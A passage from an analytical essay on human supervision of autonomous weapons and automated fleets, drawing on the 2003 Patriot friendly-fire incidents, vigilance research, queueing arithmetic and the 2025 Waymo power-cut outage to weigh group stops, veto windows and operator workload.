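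The operator could instead stop the unit at every alarm without trying to judge whether the alarm is correct. This would stop up to 95 faults but also 1,998 sound attacks. An army might accept losing 2% of its attacks when the weapon is a loitering munition that can circle and try again. It would be much less willing to accept that loss with a missile defence system, where each mistaken stop could let a real missile through.

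### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The United States deployed Patriot batteries in the Iraq war to shoot down ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged their missile defence a substantial success. The batteries also shot down the British Tornado and the US Navy F-18 described earlier, killing three airmen.

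Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriots hit two of them, or one in about 20,500. But because there were so few real missiles to engage, those two hits made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements. The same arithmetic applies to the alarm, except that the Patriot's identifications were right often enough for crews to believe them.

#### What the Tornado's crew and the Patriot's crew could not see

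The Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for a radar-seeking missile because the system's computer had classified it as one. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover types from around the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

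Two electronic checks could have corrected the error. The Tornado should have answered an encrypted query, but its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen therefore did not know that their aircraft looked hostile. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted system, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. To the Patriot crew, the unanswered query seemed to confirm the computer's classification.

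Like ARI, Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, but he does not explain how he arrived at that figure. Hardly anyone could have questioned the display that quickly. If the crew had a minute, as the British inquiry found, they had time to question it but had learned not to.

This crew decided to fire, but their decision was not an independent check, because they relied on the same classification that had caused the error. They had completed their training, which taught them to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and that the crew had followed its rules. A rule requiring human approval for each shot would have changed nothing, because the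 crew was already deciding whether to fire.

#### The F-16 and the F-18

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. Ding notes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that pilots had come to fear flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

The false missile track in the F-18 case was a "ghost track". According to Ding, Patriot radars working close together could produce these when they followed the same aircraft. Hawley explains that the interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, which is how it homed in on the F-18. The order to bring the launchers to "ready" was also a human decision, but the officer who gave it did not realise it was a decision to fire.

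#### Why supervision failed

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where many more objects are ambiguous, and has to pick out enemies among friendly aircraft, which Safeguard did not. Hawley says the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles, commanders came to rely on that mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this reliance, and an investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

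Tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Hawley found that developers did not fully fix the problem and that operator training did not cover it. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

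The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley how to produce vigilance at the right moment in a job that consists of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers people very bad at this kind of supervision and thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully autonomous one, whatever the official rules say.

Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settled the design early, and operators could not try it properly until it was too late to change. He doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because the crews had so little time and information. His argument is more persuasive for the F-18 than for the Tornado. In the F-18 case, a real ballistic missile would have left little time to check, although the Army's board of inquiry thought there was enough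 evidence at the time to abort the interceptor in flight. In the Tornado case, the British inquiry thought a crew with a better picture of the airspace would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft. Hawley also criticises the Army's buying process, so the two differ mainly in how much they expect from better crews.

#### What the Army changed

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which took away the Army's Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, after the F-18 was lost. There were no more Patriot launches in that war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Hawley points out that a missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the restriction protected aircraft by making the Patriot largely unusable.

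The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links that gave battalions a better picture of the airspace, and software that was better at identifying aircraft. The Army also began training crews on cases like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the computer's classification. By 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened the training, and Hawley reported that operators still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient.

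The improvements did not solve the problem. Around 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a larger command post, which was meant to replace the arrangement in which two people in a van made the decision. Hawley writes that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. The crews had prepared badly, so the test is weak evidence of what good training could do. But in 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

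### How much training, rotation and displays help

Rotating operators is the simplest way to reduce missed signals. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. His volunteers missed about 24% of signals over a full two-hour watch but only 16% in the first half hour, so rotation could prevent about a third of the misses. However, it requires roughly twice as many operators, and each operator taking over has to work out what every unit is doing before they can judge whether anything is wrong.

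Feedback also helps. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that periodically telling people how well they were doing reduced the decline in their vigilance, by an amount that depended on their cognitive ability. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people better at finding targets when these became rare again. An operator who never sees a fault gets no feedback about noticing faults, so an army would have to stage faults without leading operators to assume that a real one is an exercise.

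The comparison between cadets and the public gives an optimistic upper estimate of how much training helps. If training explained the whole difference, it would cut the rate at which people accept wrong advice from 18% to 8%. Even the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12, and they were answering a survey without the stress of combat.

Better displays can help more than either when the fault shows up in a measurement. In Porat and colleagues' control-room study, operators noticed a drone leaving its route in five seconds with alerts, compared with three minutes without them. A display can also mislead people by leaving something out. Ding describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system gave correct altitude readings as the aircraft climbed, but the crew reported that it was descending. The screen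 didn't show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. In the 1970s, an engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued for adding that information.

A drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck displays no abnormal reading. Training and rotation might help an operator notice the bus, but not every time. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that perfect vigilance is impossible even in theory.

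### Too many units or too little to do

An operator with too many units misses faults because other work takes up their attention, as sometimes happened to the commander at Fort Campbell. Reducing the number of units helps with this, but it doesn't help an operator who misses faults because they have too little to do to stay attentive, and it may make that problem worse.

In the worked example's queue, an operator with fewer units reaches more faults within the 12-second margin. But if the operator fails to notice 30% of faults, however many units there are, reducing the number of units cannot raise the share of faults reached in time above 70%. The 30% is illustrative, taken from the miss rate for the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment.

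| Units | Operator busy | Reached in time, if noticed | Noticed and reached in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 68% | 48% |
| 2 | 10% | 97% | 68% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 70% |

Cutting the number of weapons per operator from ten to two is well worth doing, because the operator then notices 20 more of every 100 faults. With one weapon instead of two, the operator notices only two more, and still misses 30 despite having nothing else to do.

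The assumption that the miss rate stays the same may underestimate how often operators of small teams miss faults. If each unit makes one attack a day and one attack in 1,000 goes wrong, an operator with ten units faces a fault about every 100 days, and an operator with two faces one about every 500 days. The operator with two units therefore gets less practice and has less reason to expect trouble. On the other hand, the volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly every failure, and an operator with two drones can look at each one more often. Nobody seems to know which effect is stronger over a long deployment, because experiments rarely last longer than a few hours.

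Shorter watches, staged faults and an active role in choosing targets are more likely to help a bored operator than having one fewer drone to supervise. Giving the operator unrelated work to stay alert would be risky, because it could distract them when a fault begins.

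## When many units fail at once

The queueing calculation treated faults as independent, so two units needed help at the same time only by coincidence. But units of the same type usually run the same software, carry the same sensors and rely on the same navigation signals. A single cause, such as a software error or a deceptive signal, can therefore make many units fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

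*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line in 2007, a software fault cut off their navigation, their fuel subsystems and some of their communications. The jets lost these systems because they all met the same condition on the same flight, not because parts had worn out.

Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the "aggregate damage potential" of all the autonomous weapons of one type in use at once. He contrasts these weapons with soldiers, because thousands of people are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. That is mostly right, but training can also give operators a shared habit. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust their displays, so supervisors from the same course do not provide independent checks.

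An enemy can also trigger the same failure in many units at once. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks identified pictures as animals with more than 99.6% confidence, though people saw only static or wavy lines. Identical copies of a network would all make that mistake when shown the same picture.

### Why averages hide the problem

Suppose each of 20 units has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault on any mission. If the faults are independent, two or more units fail on about one mission in 5,300, and all 20 practically never fail together. Suppose instead that one in ten of each unit's faults comes from a cause that makes every unit fail. Each unit still fails on one mission in 1,000, but all 20 fail together on one mission in 10,000.

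A maker who tests units one at a time would measure the same failure rate in both cases. The operator's average workload would also be about the same, so neither figure would show that the span of control is too large.

Mixing designs helps only if they fail for different reasons. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that in the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot walls and knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators, which stood on low ground. Two drone models from different makers can also fail together if both navigate by satellite and an enemy falsifies the signal.

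Coordination adds another shared weakness. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) points out that an enemy can attack a swarm through the messages between its members or through flaws in the software that coordinates them. Drones that people direct separately avoid that risk but need more of the operator's attention.

### Twenty faults and one operator

If 20 units fail together and each needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator attends to the first immediately. The second waits 30 seconds, the third 60, and the last 19 × 30 = 570 seconds, or nearly ten minutes. The average wait is 285 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for the same number of units in the earlier model with independent calls.

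In the worked example, where the drones reach their targets after 60 seconds, the number the operator can stop is

*(time to harm − time to notice − link and compliance)/time per unit = (60 − 15 − 3)/30 = 1.4*

In practice that means the operator stops one drone and the other 19 strike. The operator would also stop only one drone out of 10 or 100, because the span of control doesn't appear in the formula. A larger span only increases the number that strike. Even with a span of two, which kept late stops below 5% when faults were independent, the operator now fails to stop one of the two in time, every time.

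After seeing what was wrong with the first drone, a sensible operator would stop the others without judging each one for 30 seconds. If each further stop took five seconds to select and send, the first three commands would take effect after 48, 53 and 58 seconds, saving the targets of three of the 20 drones.

### One command for all of them

A group stop is a single command that stops some or all units. In this example it takes effect after 48 seconds, the same as a stop for one drone, and it would take no longer with 200 drones. Span of control therefore no longer limits how quickly the operator can send the stop.

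The shutdown command still has to work on units that are already malfunctioning. The fault that disabled the F-22s' navigation also disabled some of their communications. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the stop function separate from the software it may have to override.

Span of control still limits how quickly an operator recognises that several odd events have one cause. Someone absorbed in one drone's video may not see that four others have turned the same way. In the illustration above, an operator who confirms a fault in one drone should put the chance of a common cause at 10%. If a second drone has the same fault, the chance rises to about 99%, because two independent faults on one mission are very unlikely.

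A second look is therefore very valuable, but there may be no time for it. If it takes another 30 seconds, all the drones will have struck. It has to fit into the 12 seconds left spare in the worked example, so the operator probably needs a display that makes it possible to compare drones at a glance. Operators who are used to false alarms may also dismiss two odd tracks as two more false alarms.

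Operators in other control rooms have struggled to trace many symptoms to a few causes. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Scharre writes, operators faced a room with some 2,000 alarms. They took eight minutes to discover one closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover another that had stuck open. A weapons operator has less to work out, because to stop a group, the operator only needs to believe that the units share a fault. Engineers can look for the cause later.

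Sometimes people do recognise one error behind several reports. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov could question the warning because he had an idea of what a real attack would look like, and a supervisor needs a similar idea of what the units should be doing.

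### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis provide a well-documented civil case of many vehicles needing remote staff at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

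The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions, adding to the congestion. According to Waymo's later filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at about 5:55 PM the company suspended its service.

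Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a public hearing, mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number seems to count stops, not cars. The summary's figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve fits Waymo's percentages.

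City agencies described the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledged that its records were incomplete and that it could not easily separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

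Nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and the city received the most reports after that, between 6 and 8 PM. Stopping new rides did not clear cars that were already in the way. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, since the cars were sending requests for help as intended and the company could not provide enough help.

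Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who measured waiting times in an experiment with four simulated drones, called for regulation of how companies use remote assistance. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who handled each car separately could struggle to free them, because one car might have to move before another could.

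Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert helps staff recognise a common cause before they have worked through the queue, but disruptions have continued. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). On 18 November the company suspended service again (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). By then several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

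A team supervising weapons, like one supervising cars, can cope easily on an ordinary day and still fall far behind when one event makes many units need attention. The Waymo case does not give a number of units per operator, because the company declined at the hearing to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

The comparison also has limits. The robotaxis stopped and requested help, whereas a drone that has mistaken a bus for an army truck does neither. The stopped cars mostly just delayed people, although the delayed ambulance shows that even a stationary vehicle can be dangerous. Nobody was trying to create the surge, whereas an enemy would be. As one remedy, Waymo now notifies its cars when an area has lost power so that they request fewer confirmations. This is reasonable at a junction but would be a bad remedy to copy for weapons, because it would reduce the operator's workload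 by having the operator check less before an attack.

### When to stop everything

An operator who suspects a common fault has to weigh the cost of stopping for nothing against the harm of carrying on. Let *p* be the probability of a common fault, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the loss that a stop would prevent. If the operator stops everything, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the stop is needless only when there is no common fault. If the operator carries on, the expected cost is *pL*. Stopping is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives

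*p > C/(L + C)*

The following figures are illustrative. In peacetime, 20 armed drones patrol a border. A needless stop leaves the border unwatched for an hour, a loss of 1 point. A common fault would make the drones attack a neighbouring country's soldiers, a loss of 99 points. The threshold is 1/(99 + 1) = 1%. One confirmed fault puts *p* at 10% in the earlier example, so the operator should stop all the drones without waiting for a second confirmed fault.

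In wartime, 20 interceptor drones defend a base against an air attack. Stopping them all needlessly would let attackers through, a loss of 60 points. Leaving them running with a common fault would make them hit friendly aircraft, a loss of 40. The operator should therefore stop them all only if *p*, the probability of a common fault, is above 60/(40 + 60) = 60%. After one confirmed fault, the operator should stop only the faulty interceptor. After a second, *p* is 99%, and the operator should stop them all.

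The Patriot's history fits this reasoning. Engineers originally designed its automatic mode for nuclear war, where, as Hawley notes, tolerance for risk is very high. A needless stop during a nuclear attack could mean losing a city, so the threshold for stopping would be close to 100%. It needs to be much lower when an army uses the same mode where friendly aircraft are flying.

A crew under attack may hesitate to disarm itself even above the threshold. A needless stop could get the crew killed within minutes, whereas a wrong attack would mostly harm other people. The crew may also suspect that the enemy caused the strange behaviour to make them stop. Stopping is easier for stock exchanges, which use "circuit breakers" to halt trading when prices fall too fast. More than 1,000 of these tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that markets have a regulator that can impose such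 halts, but wars do not. The side that stops its weapons therefore has to bear the risk alone.

Commanders can reduce this hesitation by setting the threshold before the fighting starts. They also have to decide who may lift a stop. The standby order that followed the loss of the Tornado was in effect a group stop, and an officer lifted it in response to a false missile track.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and Scharre notes that nobody can accurately predict the rate of accidents in complex systems. This matters little in the border case, where the operator should stop whether *p* is 2% or 50%. In the air-defence case, an operator who can only estimate that *p* is between 40% and 80% cannot use the rule to decide.

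### One unit, a subgroup or all

The table compares the three kinds of stop when all 20 drones in the worked example may have the same fault. Times run from the start of the fault.

| Stop | Time until it takes full effect | Cost if needless | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | 48 s for the first, 618 s for all 20 | One unit's work for each stop | Choosing the wrong unit |
| Subgroup of ten | 48 s plus time to select the group | Half the mission | Leaving out faulty units |
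| All 20 | 48 s | The whole mission | Stopping sound units |

A subgroup stop is most useful in combat, because it keeps part of the defence working. Suppose ten of the interceptors run a new version of the software and the operator suspects an error in it. Stopping only those ten halves the loss from a needless stop, from 60 points to 30. If the error would still cause a loss of 40, the threshold falls from 60% to 30/(40 + 30), or 43%. A subgroup stop has little advantage in the border case, since stopping all the drones already loses little.

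The operator has to choose the right subgroup, though. If the cause is a false navigation signal, stopping only the drones with new software leaves the others attacking. Selecting the group can also take too long, as at Fort Campbell, where the commander needed six minutes to begin recalling one model of drone. Designers can define groups in advance by software version, sensor and area, so the operator only has to pick one.

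Stopping every unit avoids these mistakes but can create new dangers if they all land or turn back at once. Waymo told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Armed drones could similarly hold fire immediately and land in turn, if they have enough fuel or battery power to wait.

### If someone else sends the stop

An enemy who could trigger a group stop, or an insider with the right access, might disarm a whole force without firing a shot. Kallenborn points out that an enemy can also disable a swarm that depends on a human operator by killing or incapacitating that person, and he lists this among the reasons a state might prefer full autonomy.

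Removing the group stop would be a poor answer to this danger, because a force would then have to deal with failed or hijacked units one at a time. Defense One (2015) warned that a malfunction or cyberattack could make many autonomous weapons fail together, and that an attacker might take control of them.

Every check on who is sending a group stop also delays a genuine one. If a second person had to approve the stop and took ten seconds, only two of the worked example's 12 spare seconds would remain. That delay may be acceptable in combat, where a false stop could be disastrous. In peacetime a false stop does little harm, so one person should be able to order a group stop alone. Letting each operator stop only one subgroup would limit what a single insider could do, but if a fault affected every unit, several operators would have to recognise it in time.

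## Ways to need less of the operator's attention

An operator can safely supervise more units if each one calls less often, takes less time to deal with, or stops by itself when nobody responds. The table applies some changes like these to the illustrative queue of 20 units, where each unit runs for an average of 600 seconds before it calls and each call takes 30 seconds. A call counts as late if it waits longer than the worked example allows.

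| Change | Mean wait | Late calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 s | 74% |
| Each unit calls every 1,200 s | 23 s | 36% |
| Each call takes 15 s | 12 s | 16% |
| Two operators with ten units each | 19 s | 32% |
| Two operators sharing all 20 units | 7 s | 17% |

### Fewer calls and shorter ones

If units call half as often, the mean wait falls from about 83 seconds to about 23. The operator is then busy 48% of the time instead of 84%, and can usually clear a backlog before the next one forms. But the operator still reaches more than a third of the calls too late.

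Halving the time each call takes helps more than halving the number of calls. Both reduce the operator's workload by about the same amount, but shorter calls also take 15 seconds off the judgement in the worked example, so a drone can wait 27 seconds instead of 12. A screen that immediately shows what a drone has targeted may therefore help more than software that halves the number of calls, provided that judging faster doesn't make people judge worse.

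Operators have fewer calls to answer if units can resolve some of them on their own. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that keep searching for an answer after asking a person, and no longer need the person if they find it. Similarly, a drone could fly closer for a better picture while its call waits, and withdraw the call if the picture let it classify the target. But if the drone mistook a bus for an army truck, it would also withdraw the call, and the operator would never see the case.

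Frequent prompts can themselves be harmful. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* describes a simulation in which software prompted operators to consider new plans at three rates. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and worse overall results. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) describes another simulation, in which people fixed more robot failures when the alarms were 90% reliable than when they were 50% reliable.

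Removing an alert does not always save attention, though. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* reports an experiment in which remote operators of automated cars normally got a visual alert 10 seconds after a car stopped. Operators without the alert intervened more often, and some of the extra interventions were unnecessary. The researchers had expected these operators to miss cars that needed help.

### Which call comes first

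Ranking calls for the operator's attention shortens the wait for the most urgent ones, and operators seem to do best when they can see the ranking and choose not to follow it.

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people use six simulated robots, which sometimes failed, to search for victims. When the screen showed every alarm at once, people took a total of 933 seconds per session to detect the failures, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms. When it showed one alarm at a time in order of arrival, they took 1,120 seconds, which was not clearly better than having no alarms.

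In a second experiment with eight robots, the software showed people only the failure that was quickest to fix. In theory, this order gets the most repairs done. People fixed 17 failures on average, compared with 17.8 when they could choose which to fix. But those who could choose missed more victims, perhaps because choosing took attention away from the search.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, calculated which robot an operator should attend to at each moment. Twelve people tried the system with free choice, with advice and with the computer choosing for them. Letting the computer choose lowered the workload people reported but did not improve the results. They took about 1.6 seconds longer with each robot than when they chose freely, partly because they had to work out the situation of a robot they had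 not picked. The researchers concluded that such software should guide operators rather than dictate to them, especially since a small, unforeseen change to the system had made their model less accurate.

A ranking for weapons also has to account for deadlines. Suppose one drone will hit a crowded market in 120 seconds, another will hit a single car in 50 seconds, and the operator needs 30 seconds to stop each. If the operator starts with the market because more people are there, the second drone won't be stopped until 60 seconds have passed, which is too late to save the car. Starting with the car saves both. If the market also had only 50 seconds, the operator could save only one and should choose the market. Software can work out this order only if it has correctly identified what the drones are about to hit. If it has classified the market as a supply depot, it will put that drone at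 the bottom of the list.

### Commanding groups

Group command reduces the number of things an operator has to handle. Suppose 20 drones fly in four groups of five and send the operator 100 calls, 90 of them about something that affects a whole group, such as a route change or bad weather. One command can answer the same call from all five drones in a group, so the operator can deal with those 90 calls using 18 commands. The other ten calls concern single drones, and a problem such as a wrong target is likely to be among them. The operator must still handle these one at a time, which makes 28 things to handle instead of 100.

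The robots at Fort Campbell are the main evidence that group command works. *GURU* (2026) describes CODE, another DARPA programme, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. The aircraft therefore needed very little of the commander's attention, but the commander could not have stopped them while communications were down.

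Grouping can also make a fault harder to see. A display that shows one symbol for five drones saves the operator from following five tracks, but it may hide a drone that has turned away from the others. The display could split a group whenever one member departs from the rest, but this would not help if the whole group turned towards the wrong target.

### Veto windows

A veto window lengthens the time to harm. If a drone announces its target and then waits 30 seconds before turning towards it, the time to harm in the worked example rises from 60 seconds to 90. The announcement also gives the operator a cue that might otherwise be missing. However, every attack now requires some of the operator's attention, including attacks the operator has no reason to stop.

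These windows can overlap. Suppose several guns report targets at the same time, and each will fire after 30 seconds unless vetoed. If the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each case and a veto takes 3 seconds to take effect, the operator can check only two guns in time, and any others fire unchecked. The number of guns one operator can safely supervise this way therefore depends on how many are likely to find targets at the same time.

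A veto window also lets the attack go ahead if the operator does nothing. In the experiment with the 30-second veto, drones at the other levels of automation circled over their targets until the operator told them to fire.

Requiring approval does not prevent every wrong attack. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports eight wrong strikes in that experiment, all on targets that had already been taken off the list in a message with an audible alert. The paper's summary associates the veto with more of these errors, but operators who fired manually also made them, and the differences between designs were not statistically significant.

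Letting operators choose between approval and veto would make safety depend partly on their personality. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a US Air Force study in which highly extraverted people tended to choose a setting where the software went ahead unless they objected, while less extraverted people preferred one where it waited for their consent. The task was only analysing images, but commanders would still do well to set the rule themselves.

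### Sharing units among several operators

Two operators who each supervise 10 units respond too late to 32% of calls. If they share all 20 units and whoever is free takes the next call, that falls to 17%, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue.

However, an operator who takes over an unfamiliar drone has to work out what it is doing. If this added 10 seconds to every call, the mean wait would rise from 7 seconds to 17, nearly as long as with separate teams. The extra 10 seconds would also cut the worked example's margin from 12 seconds to 2. Sharing would then be worse than leaving each operator with ten familiar drones. It may be better for operators to keep their own drones and help a colleague only when one of the colleague's drones is already waiting.

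Wang, Lewis and Chien reported this kind of confusion in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. They had 30 pairs of people search for victims, with 24 simulated robots per pair. Pairs who controlled all the robots jointly found more victims than those who divided them up, but also missed more who appeared on camera. Under joint control, nearly half of the marks placed on the shared map led to deletions, compared with about 16% when each person had their own robots. Operators who share armed drones could similarly cancel each other's stops, or each assume that the other had sent one. Either operator should therefore be able to stop any drone, but only the person responsible for it should be able to restart it.

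A second operator frees up attention. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs in a simulated search for bombs and mines. In the harder version, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt 27% less time pressure. Pairs found fewer mines per person, partly because the remaining mines became harder to find. For remote shutdown, the spare attention is the reason to have a second operator, even if an army gets less work from each one.

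Whetten and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20% penalty for communication. The model assumes that spare attention improves a robot's performance, so the result illustrates the benefit but does not prove it.

### Changing the number of units with workload

Software could take units away from an overloaded operator and return them later. The queueing calculation supports this, because removing a unit shortens the wait more when the operator is busy than when the operator is idle. Direct evidence is thin, because the Air Force researchers varied the level of automation but not the number of vehicles.

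In one study, people did better when the software took over more of an image task as their performance fell. But in a later test with 24 people, changing the software's share based on time did not give significantly different results from changing it based on performance. It is therefore unclear whether measuring the operator helped. The changes themselves may have kept people alert.

An early version of the software also tended to keep automation high. People performed well with more automation, so their results rarely met the conditions for handing work back to them, and the researchers had to loosen those conditions. A rule for setting the number of drones could have a similar flaw. If it added drones during every quiet period, the operator would be supervising the most drones just before the first serious fault.

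Letting operators decide how many drones to supervise does not solve this. In an earlier study by Crandall and colleagues, people given eight robots could have done better by using only six, but just 3 of 16 left any unused. It would be safer to fix a maximum in advance and use measured workload only to lower it. Drones taken off an operator's workload should then hold fire, because other operators may be just as busy.

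Frequent changes can also confuse operators about what the software will do. Ruff and Calhoun report that people made errors when they were wrong about the current setting. The order that made a Patriot fire at an American F-18 in 2003 involved a similar misunderstanding.

### Limits on area, duration and target type

Limits set before launch reduce the damage a fault can do when the operator never responds, which is part of what Scharre calls damage potential. They do not speed up any step of the operator's work.

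A limit on flight time is the simplest. A drone flying at 25 m/s can travel 90 km from its launch point in an hour, but only 15 km in 10 minutes. Cutting the flight time to a sixth cuts the area within reach to a thirty-sixth. A timer also needs no picture or radio signal, so an enemy has few ways to interfere with it.

A limit on where a drone may operate depends on the drone's estimate of its position. If an enemy falsifies the satellite signal, the drone can leave the permitted area while its software still places it inside. Designers can reduce this danger by having the drone check its position a second way, such as by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

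A limit on target type gives the least protection against the error in the worked example. A drone allowed to attack only army trucks will still attack a bus it has classified as an army truck. Such a limit works better when it relies on a difference that is hard to mistake. An interceptor that can attack only fast objects high in the air will not hit a bus, though it could still hit an airliner.

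### Authority that expires

A weapon's permission to attack can also be set to expire unless someone renews it. If the operator doesn't renew it because they are overwhelmed, injured or out of contact, the weapon stops.

*AllPath* (2026) describes a civilian trading program that can revise its own strategies. If the account falls more than a set fraction below its peak, the program needs a person's approval for each revision until a person resets it. A weapon could similarly go back to asking for approval after a suspicious event. But such an event can be harder to detect than a fall in an account balance, because a drone that has attacked a bus may record the attack as a success.

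Renewing permissions also takes up some of the attention it is meant to save. If an operator needs 5 seconds to check and renew each of 20 drones, a full round takes 100 seconds. With permissions that last five minutes, renewals take up a third of the operator's time. Stopping the drone in the worked example would require a permission that lapses within a minute, which is less time than a round of 20 takes. A single button that renewed all 20 would be quick, but operators could easily get used to pressing it without checking the drones.

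Expiry gives little protection when the operator is present but has not noticed a fault, because the operator will probably renew the faulty drone along with the others.

### When contact is lost

If a unit stops whenever it loses contact, a faulty unit won't keep operating after its link breaks. In the civil drone simulation by Xu and colleagues, drones that the pilot was not controlling could hold position or return home after a critical problem. Interrupting the flight this way does little harm when the drone is inspecting a building.

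If an armed drone stops its attack when it loses contact with its operator, the enemy has an easy defence, because jamming the link also ends the attack. The enemy may capture a drone that lands, and one that circles can run out of fuel. A drone that continues its attack avoids these problems, but nobody can correct it if it has the wrong target.

Averages help explain why armed forces prefer drones that continue their attacks after losing contact. Suppose jamming cuts off 30 of every 100 drones and one attack in 1,000 would be wrong. An army whose drones stop when they lose contact gives up 30 attacks in every 100. If the drones continue, the army gains 999 sound attacks for each wrong one. Commanders under pressure may well accept that trade-off, particularly if the people harmed by the wrong attack are not their own.

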